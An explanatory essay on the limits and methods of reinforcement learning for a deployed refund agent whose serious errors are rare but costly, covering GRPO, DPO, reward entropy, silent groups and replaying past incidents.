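# Reinforcement learning for improving deployed agents when failures are rare but costly

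## Deployed agents, reward-based training and costly failures

Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error. The system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to turn language models into agents, which write text but also take actions through tools, such as searching a database, editing a file or paying out money. It works best when attempts cost little and both success and failure are common. Agents in commercial use may not meet either condition. Once the operator has dealt with the common faults, the remaining failures may happen only once in thousands of tasks but cost a great deal each time.

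An imaginary retailer's refund agent handles 100,000 customer conversations a month. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the claim against the company's business rules, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a member of staff. In one conversation out of 10,000, it makes a serious error, such as paying a large trade refund to someone with no right to it. The other 9,999 give no sign that anything is wrong. With a failure rate *p* of 0.0001 and a failure cost *C* of $20,000, the retailer should expect 10 errors and $200,000 of losses a month, or $2 per conversation.

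### What an operator can change

The retailer can change two parts of its agent, the model and the harness. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that encode the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. The harness is the prompts, tools, routing and code around the model.

Most operators seem to leave the weights alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the agents studied, 70% ran on off-the-shelf models with prompting and no weight tuning, and 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Teams preferred prompting to reinforcement learning because it needs fewer examples and copes better with a change of model. The data date from April to November 2025 and skew towards the researchers' professional networks,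 so the exact percentages deserve little confidence. The teams' reasons still matter, because reinforcement learning has to beat an easier fix that operators already know how to make. These teams also reported reliability as their biggest development problem, so the easier fixes had evidently not been enough.

### From a rollout to a weight update

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. For the refund agent, it runs from the customer's first message to the closed case. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally separates the two kinds of action in a rollout: text, which leaves the outside world unchanged, and tool calls, which fetch information or change something. The agent sees only part of the situation. For example, it can read the order record but can't see whether the parcel actually arrived.

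The reward is the number that scores the rollout. The simplest choice here is 1 if the case closes without a serious error and 0 if it does not. Training tries to raise the average reward *J* over all the rollouts that the policy would produce. Write π for the policy, θ for its weights, and *a* and *s* for the action and the situation at step *t*. The basic policy-gradient update is then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right], \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

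where τ is a rollout and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. The advantage *A* measures how much better or worse things went than a baseline. If it is positive, the update makes the action more likely; if it is negative, less likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the policy gradient from the probability of a whole rollout, which is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and differentiating removes the environment's terms because they do not depend on the policy's parameters, θ. The retailer therefore needs only sampled rollouts and their scores, not a mathematical model of customers or banks. But a mistake missing from the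 sample contributes nothing to the estimated gradient, however expensive it would have been.

One could use the raw reward in place of the advantage, but the estimate would be very noisy. Subtracting a baseline cuts the noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, trains a second model to predict the baseline, usually one about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It runs the same task *G* times and lets the rollouts serve as each other's baseline:

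$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose *G* is 64 and 16 rollouts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If 63 succeed and one fails, the failure gets −7.9 and each success gets +0.13. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the advantages in lopsided groups, and Lambert discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division for this reason. The lone failure would then get −0.98. If all 64 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant in the formula, but it only prevents division by zero in such a group and leaves the advantages at zero.

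GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model. It stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved a set distance from its old value, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

In the original GRPO experiment, *DeepSeekMath* trained a model with 7 billion weights on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The starting accuracy matters too, because a model that gets about half its problems right will produce many groups with both right and wrong answers. Scoring each answer also costs almost nothing. The refund agent starts at 99.99% accuracy, so far fewer of its groups would contain both.

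GRPO also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage when it scores only the final outcome, and this weakness grows with the length of the task. If the agent checks the order correctly, quotes the right rule, writes a polite reply and then pays the wrong account, the update makes all four actions less likely. The undeserved penalties on the correct steps average out over many varied rollouts, but may not over a handful. Zhang and colleagues describe assigning credit to single steps in long tasks as largely unsolved.

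### Learning from examples and from preferences

The retailer has two simpler ways to change the weights. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which staff would write out how the agent should have handled the failed conversations, and training would raise the probability of each token in those answers. The loss is the same as in a language model's original training, except that it skips the customer's words, which the agent doesn't need to learn to write. This method needs no reward, and ten failures yield ten usable examples straight away.

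The method provides no negative signal, because nothing in the training data marks the wrong payment as wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that models which learn tool use by imitation reproduce fixed patterns and struggle to recover from errors they have not seen. They are surveying reinforcement learning and clearly favor it, but their concern is fair for an agent whose remaining failures are, almost by definition, unusual cases.

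Preference optimization does use a negative signal. It needs pairs of responses to the same input, one better than the other, and a failed conversation together with a staff correction makes such a pair. The best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from how far training has shifted the log-probability of a response *y*:

$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

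It then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c) - h(y_r)]\big)$$

averaged over the pairs. Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y* with subscript *c* the chosen response and with *r* the rejected one, π with subscript "ref" a frozen copy of the model, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a setting that controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens.

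But training depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Lambert points out that in practice both probabilities can fall, with the rejected response's falling further, and that some of the lost probability may go to responses that appear nowhere in the data. This hardly matters when training a chatbot's tone, but it could replace a refund agent's known $20,000 mistake with an unknown one.

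DPO also usually learns from a fixed set of texts, often written by other models. Reinforcement learning of the kind above is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on what it currently produces, so the training corrects its own habits. This difference is probably one reason DPO does slightly worse in several comparisons that Lambert cites. Large developers tend to combine the methods. The 2026 recipes he describes for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra begin with supervised fine-tuning, use reinforcement learning to train specialist models, and then merge the specialists into one model by on-policy training.

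### The cycle after release

Work on an agent continues after its release. While the agent serves customers, the operator records what it does and someone finds the failures. The team then updates the weights or the harness, tests the result, and either deploys the new version or rejects it. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, treat this loop of deployment, analysis and redeployment as the normal form of applied reinforcement learning, with people overseeing the analysis between rounds. They observe that most of the famous successes avoided the loop. The agent that beat champion players at the racing game Gran Turismo, for example, trained entirely in a faithful simulator and then ran unchanged, because the game stayed the same. A refund agent has no simulator of that quality, and the products, the business rules and the tricks people use to claim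 money they are not owed all change.

Companies have sped up parts of the cycle. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-support system at Airbnb in which human support staff label the model's output while they work. They record which of two replies they prefer, whether they used the suggestion and why, whether the retrieved information was relevant, and what was missing. Retraining cycles shrank from months to weeks, and in a pilot the helpfulness of replies rose by 8.4% and staff adoption by 4.5%. Helpfulness and adoption measure everyday quality, for which ordinary conversations provide plenty of data, but an error in one conversation out of 10,000 would not noticeably change either measure.

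Failures can be hard to find if the operator relies on users to report them. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes how NVInfo AI, an internal assistant at Nvidia, logs each answer, the reasoning behind it and the user's feedback, with reasons, in one store for analysis. This works when a bad answer hurts the user. But a customer who has received $20,000 by mistake has little reason to complain, so the retailer may learn of the error only when somebody reconciles the accounts.

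Testing looks like the weakest part of the process. *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products, in which 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their product, 70.4% relied on developers who tested as a side task, and 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria. The survey is small and concerned ordinary quality, but rare, serious errors are even harder to test for. If one in 10,000 refund conversations contained a serious error, a test set of 1,000 would contain 0.1 on average, so an update that failed to reduce these errors, or made them more common, could easily pass.

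### When repeated correction is enough

How much this matters depends on how much harm a single error can do. In a post titled *low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. Developers then don't need to foresee the tricky cases. When the inputs change, the system will do badly for a while, but retraining on the new data restores its performance, and the bad periods do little harm in total.

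Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss that one decision can cause, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before training can catch up, and *T* the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that behaves as intended, to order ρ*k*√*T*. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the loss per decision shrinks over time. The guarantee holds for convex problems, where the error surface is bowl-shaped. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, but Christiano expects a similar result for them on heuristic grounds. The argument also assumes that the reward measures what people care about.

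For the refund agent, ρ is about $20,000 and, with monthly retraining, *k* is 100,000. Their product, $2 billion, is the damage if every conversation between two updates went wrong. The actual loss is a ten-thousandth of that, but one model handles all the conversations, so a fault introduced by an update repeats across them. An update that raised the failure rate to 1% would cost $20 million within a month. Both ρ and *k* can also be lowered without training. A cap on what the agent may pay without a human signature lowers ρ, and catching errors within a day and acting on them at once lowers *k*.

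When an agent works in a high-stakes setting, such as choosing drug doses or opening the gates of a dam, one error is enough to cause serious damage, and retraining the agent afterwards is too late to prevent it. Christiano calls this side of the problem "handling catastrophes" and says he does not quite know how to formulate it.

The refund agent falls between these two cases. A large retailer can survive ten such errors a month, so repeated correction is a legitimate strategy. But Christiano's argument relies on each decision having a small payoff, which keeps the amount of data reasonable. Here the whole loss comes from one conversation in 10,000, and training on the average outcome has almost nothing to learn from until that conversation occurs.

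Samples, computing power and explanation therefore limit how far reinforcement learning can help. The retailer collects about ten failures a month, and a reward that records only success or failure provides very little information when nearly every rollout succeeds. One pass over the questions in the *DeepSeekMath* experiment, at 64 answers each, would produce about 9.2 million scored answers, equivalent to more than seven years of the retailer's traffic.

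Simulated customers could supply more rollouts, but simulating them takes computing power. If the simulation is faithful, failures are as rare in it as in deployment, and the retailer must simulate about 100,000 conversations to see ten of them. On-policy training also needs fresh rollouts after each update, so the retailer would have to keep running simulations throughout training to reduce a loss of $200,000 a month.

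Weight updates are also hard to explain, and more data or chips will not help. An auditor, meaning anyone outside the development team with a legal or contractual right to ask, will want to know what the retailer changed after a failure and on what evidence. If the retailer changed a business rule, it can show the old wording next to the new. A weight update shifts a vast number of weights by tiny amounts, and GRPO spreads one score over the whole rollout, so the retailer cannot tell even from a complete training log which of the agent's steps the update corrected.

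## How much a rare failure can teach a reward-trained agent

On average, a pass/fail reward like the refund agent's cannot carry more information than its entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the outcome was beforehand:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. At *p* = 0.0001, each conversation has an entropy of about 0.0015 bits, so it takes roughly 680 conversations to match one coin flip, and the retailer's 100,000 conversations a month carry at most 147 bits. The ten failures account for nine-tenths of that. Each carries 13.3 bits because it is so unexpected, while the 99,990 successes carry about 14 bits in total.

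*STRIDE* (2026) formally states that a reward cannot convey more information about the correct steps than its own entropy. It also points out that very different mistakes receive the same score. For example, paying the wrong account and misreading a business rule both earn a 0, so the model cannot learn from the score where it went wrong or why. The limit also assumes that scores are correct. If nobody notices an overpayment, the conversation earns a 1 and training reinforces the mistake.

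### How often a group contains a failure

A customer will not hold the same conversation 16 times, so the retailer would have to build its GRPO groups from simulated or recorded conversations. Suppose for now that every conversation is equally risky. The probability that all *G* rollouts in a group receive the same reward is

$$(1-p)^G + p^G$$

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group silent when its rollouts all succeed or all fail. With groups of 16, 99.84% are silent and the other 0.16% are informative, meaning that they contain both a success and a failure. A batch of 512 groups takes 8,192 rollouts and yields 0.82 informative groups on average, and about 44% of batches contain none.

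*ExTra* (2026) proves that in a silent group, only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, if the developer uses one, can still change the weights. So in nearly half of its batches, the retailer would pay for 8,192 rollouts and get either no update or a slight pull back towards the old model.

Larger groups do not help much. A group of 64 is four times as likely to contain a failure as a group of 16, but 8,192 rollouts make only a quarter as many groups, so the expected number of informative groups is still 0.82. The retailer gets about one informative group per 10,000 rollouts unless its groups contain thousands of rollouts.

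The few informative groups do teach something. For *k* successes among *G* rollouts, Bay and Yearick show that the GRPO update for one task is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where the two *s* terms are the average gradients of the log-probability for the successful and the failed rollouts. The difference between them gives the direction of the update, and σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, scales it. A lone failure among 16 gives a σ of 0.24, about half the maximum of 0.5 for an even split. The signal is respectable when it comes, but averaged over all groups it is about 4% of what very large groups would give. Bay and Yearick's formula for reaching 95% asks for groups of at least 25,000 at this failure rate, and they warn that it understates the need near the extremes.

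Silent groups are already a problem in ordinary training. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent. *EP-GRPO* (2026) logged a training run on the MATH benchmark and found equal rewards in 58.77% of 16,882 steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in the run. That run still had an informative group in roughly two steps out of five, compared with one group in 625 for the refund agent.

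The assumption of equal risk is probably wrong, and the error matters a good deal. The same overall failure rate can come from a small risk in every conversation or a large risk in a few unusual ones. The table compares three cases with an overall failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, using groups of 16.

| Where the failures occur | Rollouts per informative group, drawing on all conversations | Rollouts per informative group, drawing only on risky ones |
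|---|---:|---:|
| Every conversation fails 0.01% of the time | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 conversation in 1,000 is risky and fails 10% of the time | 20,000 | 20 |
| 1 conversation in 10,000 is risky and fails 99% of the time | 1.1 million | 110 |

In the last case, the agent almost always fails at a rare kind of conversation. Even when the retailer samples one, all 16 rollouts usually fail, so the group again provides no training signal. If the agent failed every time, adding more rollouts would not help. The final column shows why replaying past incidents is attractive if the retailer can tell which conversations are risky.

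### Why a larger penalty does not replace more failures

It seems natural to make up for rarity with severity, and score a serious error at −20,000 instead of 0. Suppose the retailer sees some number of failures in *N* rollouts and uses it to estimate the expected loss per conversation, *pC*. The standard deviation of the estimate is *C* times the square root of *p*(1−*p*)/*N*. Dividing by the true value gives the relative error:

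$$\frac{C\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{pC} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}$$

The relative error in the estimated loss doesn't depend on how much each failure costs. Whether a failure costs $20 or $20 million, a month of conversations gives an error of about 32%, and reducing it to 10% takes a million conversations, or ten months. For a single batch of 8,192 rollouts, the error is about 110%, larger than the loss itself. If costs vary from failure to failure, the retailer needs more rollouts for the same precision, and twice as many if the standard deviation of the costs equals their mean.

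Policy gradients behave the same way, because multiplying the reward by *C* multiplies both the signal and the noise. Researchers who only want to measure rare failures face this problem too. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, call direct sampling highly inefficient for this, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that observing a rare event even once can take an impractically large number of runs.

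The cost still affects what the agent should learn. A policy that refers many harmless trade refunds to staff may score better than one that pays them promptly if the penalty is 20,000, but may not if it is 20. *C* therefore belongs in the reward whenever the retailer has to weigh serious errors against speed or customer satisfaction, although raising it does not make ten failures as informative as a thousand.

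Standard GRPO removes the cost altogether when rewards take only two values. Let a success score 0 and a failure −*C*, and let *m* of the *G* rollouts fail. The group's mean is −*mC*/*G* and its standard deviation is *C* times the square root of *m*(*G*−*m*), divided by *G*. The advantage of a failed rollout is then

$$\hat{A}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{-C + mC/G}{C\sqrt{m(G-m)}/G} = -\sqrt{\frac{G-m}{m}}$$

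In a group of 16 attempts with one failure, the failure gets an advantage of −3.9 and each success gets +0.26, however severe the failure was. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes the extreme case, a group of two, where dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. With finer scores, advantages partly reflect the relative sizes of reward differences within a group, but not between groups. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The first group's spread is ten times as wide, but the formula assigns both groups the same advantages.

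This could badly misdirect the retailer's training. If the agent also makes a $20 mistake in 1% of conversations, about 93 times as many groups would contain that mistake as the serious one, and a lone small mistake would produce as strong an update as a lone serious one. Most of the training signal would therefore go to the small mistakes, even though they cost the retailer only $0.20 per conversation on average, compared with $2 for the serious ones.

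### Variants that keep the cost in the update

Dr. GRPO, introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) both omit the division by the standard deviation. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. Bay and Yearick prove that the two methods' advantages differ only by a factor of *G*/(*G*−1), where *G* is the number of rollouts in the group, and a change in the learning rate can offset this. A lone failure of cost *C* among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of −0.94*C* under Dr. GRPO and −*C* under RLOO, so under either method the advantage for a $20,000 error is a thousand times as large as for a $20 one.

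Leaving out the division has its own price. In very large groups, the division gives a small improvement on a task a weight of

$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is 2 for a task that fails half the time and about 100 at the refund agent's failure rate. With plain 0/1 rewards, then, the division favours rare failures, and removing it takes that emphasis away. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 tasks, each with a policy reduced to a single number. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. Those tasks began with rare successes, but the formula treats rare failures in the same way. The retailer should therefore drop the division only if it also puts the cost into the reward.

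Real training runs give mixed results. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* reports that training on open-ended tasks with graded rewards improved faster and peaked higher without dividing by the spread. *GDPO* (2026) removed the division when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Average accuracy barely changed, from 30.18% to 29.26%, but the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 76.33% to zero. A refund agent also calls tools and would probably have several rewards, so I would give the *GDPO* result more weight here. However, *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the spread amplifies gradient noise on tasks whose rewards hardly vary, as in almost every refund conversation.

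Rescaling cannot add a failure to a group that has none. *Selective Rollout* (2026) observes that such variants change the size of the gradient on mixed groups but do not reduce the computation spent on wasted rollouts. DAPO, another GRPO variant, keeps the division but discards silent groups after running them and draws new ones until the batch is full. To fill a batch of 512 at the refund agent's failure rate, it would need about 5.1 million rollouts, or 51 months of the retailer's traffic, for a single update. GRESO saves computation by predicting from earlier passes which tasks will produce silent groups and skipping them. That works for mathematics problems the model has mastered, but it could also skip a refund conversation with a hidden one-in-10,000 fault, because that conversation would look mastered too.

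Discarding groups whose responses all get the same reward also distorts the credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that on very easy tasks the remaining groups overstate the advantage of a correct response, whether or not advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, take an agent that fails once in 10,000 attempts, with rewards of 0 or 1 and no division. In a group of 15 successes and one failure, each success gets an advantage of 0.0625. Its true advantage over the agent's average is 0.0001, so training gives it 625 times the credit it should.

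### Why training starves itself

Suppose the retailer accepts the cost and training begins to work. As the failure becomes rarer, the model samples it less often, so training has fewer chances to reduce its remaining probability. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) described this problem in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* and tested it on a case small enough to calculate exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and added up the probability of every completion containing a listed bad word. Standard methods cut that probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. Their method, RePULSe, which deliberately samples bad outputs, kept reducing it. They also note that penalizing bad outputs more heavily usually lowers average performance.

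A simple model shows how severe the slowdown is. Suppose a single weight sets the log-odds of the failure. The expected update to that weight is proportional to *p*, because only sampled failures correct it. When *p* is small, the effect of a given change in the log-odds is also proportional to *p*. Each update therefore changes the failure rate by about

$$\Delta p \approx -\eta p^2$$

where η combines the learning rate, the penalty and other fixed settings. Equivalently, 1/*p* grows by about η per update. Going from one failure in 100 to one in 1,000 takes 900/η updates, while going from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 takes 90,000/η. GRPO's division changes η but not this pattern, as long as groups are small enough that most contain no failure.

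A larger penalty raises η if the algorithm keeps the penalty in the update. But each failure then changes the model more based on a single rollout, and the correct steps in that rollout are wrongly penalized in proportion.

The opposite problem arises when the remedy is something the agent hardly ever does, such as asking the accounts team to confirm a new bank account. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models trained from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest four times in five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. For the most reliable locks, the best policy is to switch to the hammer after the key fails twice.

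When the switch appeared in at most one of 232 such decisions in the training games, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. The runs instead cut the models' small initial probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. The key usually worked, so rewards kept reinforcing its use. Training could have the same effect on the refund agent, because most of the successful rollouts alongside a failed one would be ordinary payments that happened to be safe.

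Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues predicted which runs would learn using the expected number of groups with at least one rollout that used the hammer and won. A run had a 10% chance of learning with about ten such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. This number mattered more than the number of attempts. With 102,400 attempts, nine out of ten runs learned to switch when the attempts were in groups of 4 or 16, but only one in ten did with groups of 256. Showing 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from one to ten out of ten.

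If the threshold of 35 applied here, the retailer would need about 350,000 rollouts for an even chance of success, assuming all its conversations are equally risky. I doubt the number carries over, because the models had at most 85 million parameters, the puzzle world was artificial, and the groups contained rare successes rather than rare failures. The more useful lesson is to estimate the number of informative groups before paying for a run. Near the threshold, success depends on luck, so one unsuccessful run would not prove much.

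In the same experiment, runs that learned the switch usually learned it for all nine tested rules at once. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. If the refund agent's $20,000 error shares a cause with a more common mistake, such as trusting an account number that the customer typed, training on the common mistake might reduce both. The simple model leaves out this possible way around the slowdown, though the retailer would have to test it before relying on it.

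### The dispute over how little a reward contains

The retailer's 147 bits a month are relevant to a wider debate about whether reinforcement learning is inherently inefficient. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that it is. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and Ord estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits later. A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit for a whole rollout, which may run to 10,000 tokens or, for long agent tasks, more than a million.

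Ord adds in a footnote that the reward provides less information as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%, and that this could be an issue for training aimed at reliability above 99%. The refund agent's success rate is already well above 99%. If each conversation took 10,000 tokens, its reward would provide about 0.00000015 bits per token, some 20 million times less than late pretraining.

The technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view by splitting efficiency into samples per unit of computing power and bits per sample. He was mainly concerned with models that almost always fail. Such a model learns almost nothing from a batch with no successes, while a batch with one success produces an abrupt, noisy update. Patel suggests keeping the success rate well away from 0% and 100%, for instance by matching the difficulty of tasks to the model's ability. The entropy formula is symmetrical,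 so the same problem arises when a model almost always succeeds.

Patel's comparison with supervised learning needs care when the model is almost always right. Patel credits supervised learning with −log *p* bits when the correct answer had probability *p*, and reward with the full entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome. For an answer the model gives 99.99% of the time, this makes the reward look ten times as informative as being told the answer. But the first figure covers only the case where the model's most likely answer is right, while the second averages over both outcomes. If both are averaged, the correct answer is always at least as informative as the reward, because anyone who knows it can work out whether the model's guess was right. So when the retailer's staff correct a failed conversation, the correction contains all the information in the conversation's reward of 0, and more.

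In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge replied that the arithmetic is right but does not explain why reinforcement learning works so well on language models. Strong gains often appear in as few as ten training steps, and near-perfect performance on a task may take only hundreds or thousands of steps. Millidge's explanation is that the bits in a reward concern only success at the task. Pretraining supplies far more bits, but most of them help the model predict words that have little bearing on success, so they act as noise for the task. Millidge also points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts, which gives a training signal on every token, tends to work less well than policy gradients.

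There is good experimental support for this. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 7 billion weights through an add-on with only 13 adjustable numbers, or 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning through the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that a rank-1 LoRA, a small add-on, matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The company's run on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. It estimated that this supplied at most 320,000 bits, while the add-on had 3 million parameters. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that 68.5% to 96% of parameters did not change during reinforcement learning.

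Part of Millidge's reply clearly still holds when failures are rare. The refund agent already handles 9,999 out of 10,000 conversations correctly, so the change it needs may well be small. The 13 numbers in the experiment by Morris and colleagues hold 208 bits, not far above the 147 that the retailer collects in a month. A small total of bits does not by itself make improvement impossible, and entropy alone does not show that the retailer's ten failures are worthless.

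But the model needed far more than 208 bits of reward to find good values for those numbers. Morris and colleagues trained it for three passes over 7,500 problems with four samples per problem, or 90,000 rollouts. At the starting accuracy of 76%, each reward could carry up to 0.8 bits, so the total was at most about 72,000 bits. The same number of refund conversations would carry at most 133 bits. Morris and colleagues explain their result by saying that features which affect the reward keep correlating with it as the model resamples, while irrelevant variation cancels out. With only nine or ten failures, irrelevant features can easily correlate with failure by chance. If six of the failures happen to involve customers who wrote in capital letters, the model may learn to treat capital letters as a warning sign.

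The claim about speed does not hold for the refund agent on ordinary traffic. Ten steps with 512 groups each would give a model that succeeds half the time more than 5,000 informative groups, but would give the refund agent only about eight, from 82,000 rollouts. Millidge accepts that a model needs a reasonable success rate before reinforcement learning can begin, and that developers often have to create it with earlier training on similar tasks. The refund agent instead needs a reasonable *failure* rate in the conversations it trains on. If the retailer can arrange one, Millidge's account of why training works should apply again. On ordinary traffic, Ord's and Patel's pessimism seems to me more justified.

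The entropy limit applies to the score, and the retailer knows much more about a failure than that. Ord mentions that graded rewards could convey more than one bit, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, a 100-token note from the employee who investigated an incident would contain about 300 bits, twice what the month's rewards can carry. Unlike a 0 at the end of the conversation, the note could identify both the step and the cause of the failure, for example that the agent took the account number from the customer's message and never compared it with the order.

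## Making failures more frequent or weightier in training

In ordinary traffic, the refund agent produces about one informative group, containing both a success and a failure, per 10,000 rollouts. The retailer can get more of these groups by replaying situations where the agent has already failed, or by training a second model to find bad outputs. It can also change the training objective so that each failure counts for more.

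### Replaying an incident

To replay an incident, the retailer needs the conversation up to the mistake, along with the order data, account data and business rules as they stood at the time. It loads these into a copy of the system that cannot pay out real money, lets the current agent continue from there 16 times, and scores each attempt. Scoring is fast because the investigation has already identified the right account.

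Suppose the agent repeats the error in 30% of attempts. The share of informative groups is then

$$1 - 0.7^{16} - 0.3^{16} \approx 0.997$$

A batch of 512 groups yields about 510 informative ones, compared with 0.82 on ordinary traffic. Each score provides up to 0.88 bits of information, about 600 times as much as before. The training algorithm stays the same, but the retailer runs its rollouts on cases where the outcome is uncertain.

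The 30% is an assumption, and the benefit depends heavily on it.

| Error rate when replayed | Informative groups of 16 | Rollouts per informative group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 81% | 20 |
| 30% | 99.7% | 16 |
| 5% | 56% | 29 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1,008 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 10,008 |

Risky conversations produce more than their share of incidents, which helps. If conversation *x* fails with probability *p*(*x*), a randomly chosen incident recurs on replay with an average probability of

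$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p(x)]}$$

If one conversation in 1,000 fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail, a replayed failure will recur 10% of the time. If every conversation fails 0.01% of the time, a replayed failure will recur 0.01% of the time, and replay is no better than ordinary traffic. The retailer can find out which case is closer to its own by replaying ten incidents 50 times each. This takes only 500 rollouts, and an incident that recurs in more than 6% of replays has at least a 95% chance of recurring at least once in 50 attempts.

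Learning from replay slows as the error becomes rarer, because fewer groups are informative. But even a partial fix would save a lot of money. If all ten monthly errors came from situations where the agent fails 30% of the time, the retailer would meet about 33 such situations a month, and cutting the failure rate to 1% would reduce its monthly losses from $200,000 to about $6,700.

That figure assumes the improvement carries over to new conversations, which is much less certain. With ten incidents and thousands of rollouts on each, the agent could learn to refuse these particular customers or account numbers. Changing the names, amounts and order histories in each replay makes such memorization harder. The retailer should also keep some incidents out of training and check whether the error becomes rarer on those too.

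Where rollouts start also matters. Starting just before the wrong payment keeps them short and confines the update to the last few actions, so GRPO penalizes fewer correct steps by mistake. But if the agent went wrong ten steps earlier, when it copied an account number from the customer's message, rollouts that start late won't include that step, and training can't correct it. Developers can use the investigator's account of the incident to choose the starting point.

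### Building a copy of the workplace

Replay needs an environment that the retailer can reset and run many times in parallel. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable before reinforcement learning can make much progress on it. Software is grindable because a developer can give a thousand agents copies of the same code and have them all attempt the same missing feature. Amazon, however, would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout on its website. Developers can build clones of common applications instead, but Patel describes this as labour-intensive and hard to scale, at least until coding agents can build faithful clones themselves.

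Patel's evidence is that AI has improved more slowly at operating computers than at coding or mathematics, although success is easy to check in all three. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because Patel also mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual training data and the amount of context that video uses.

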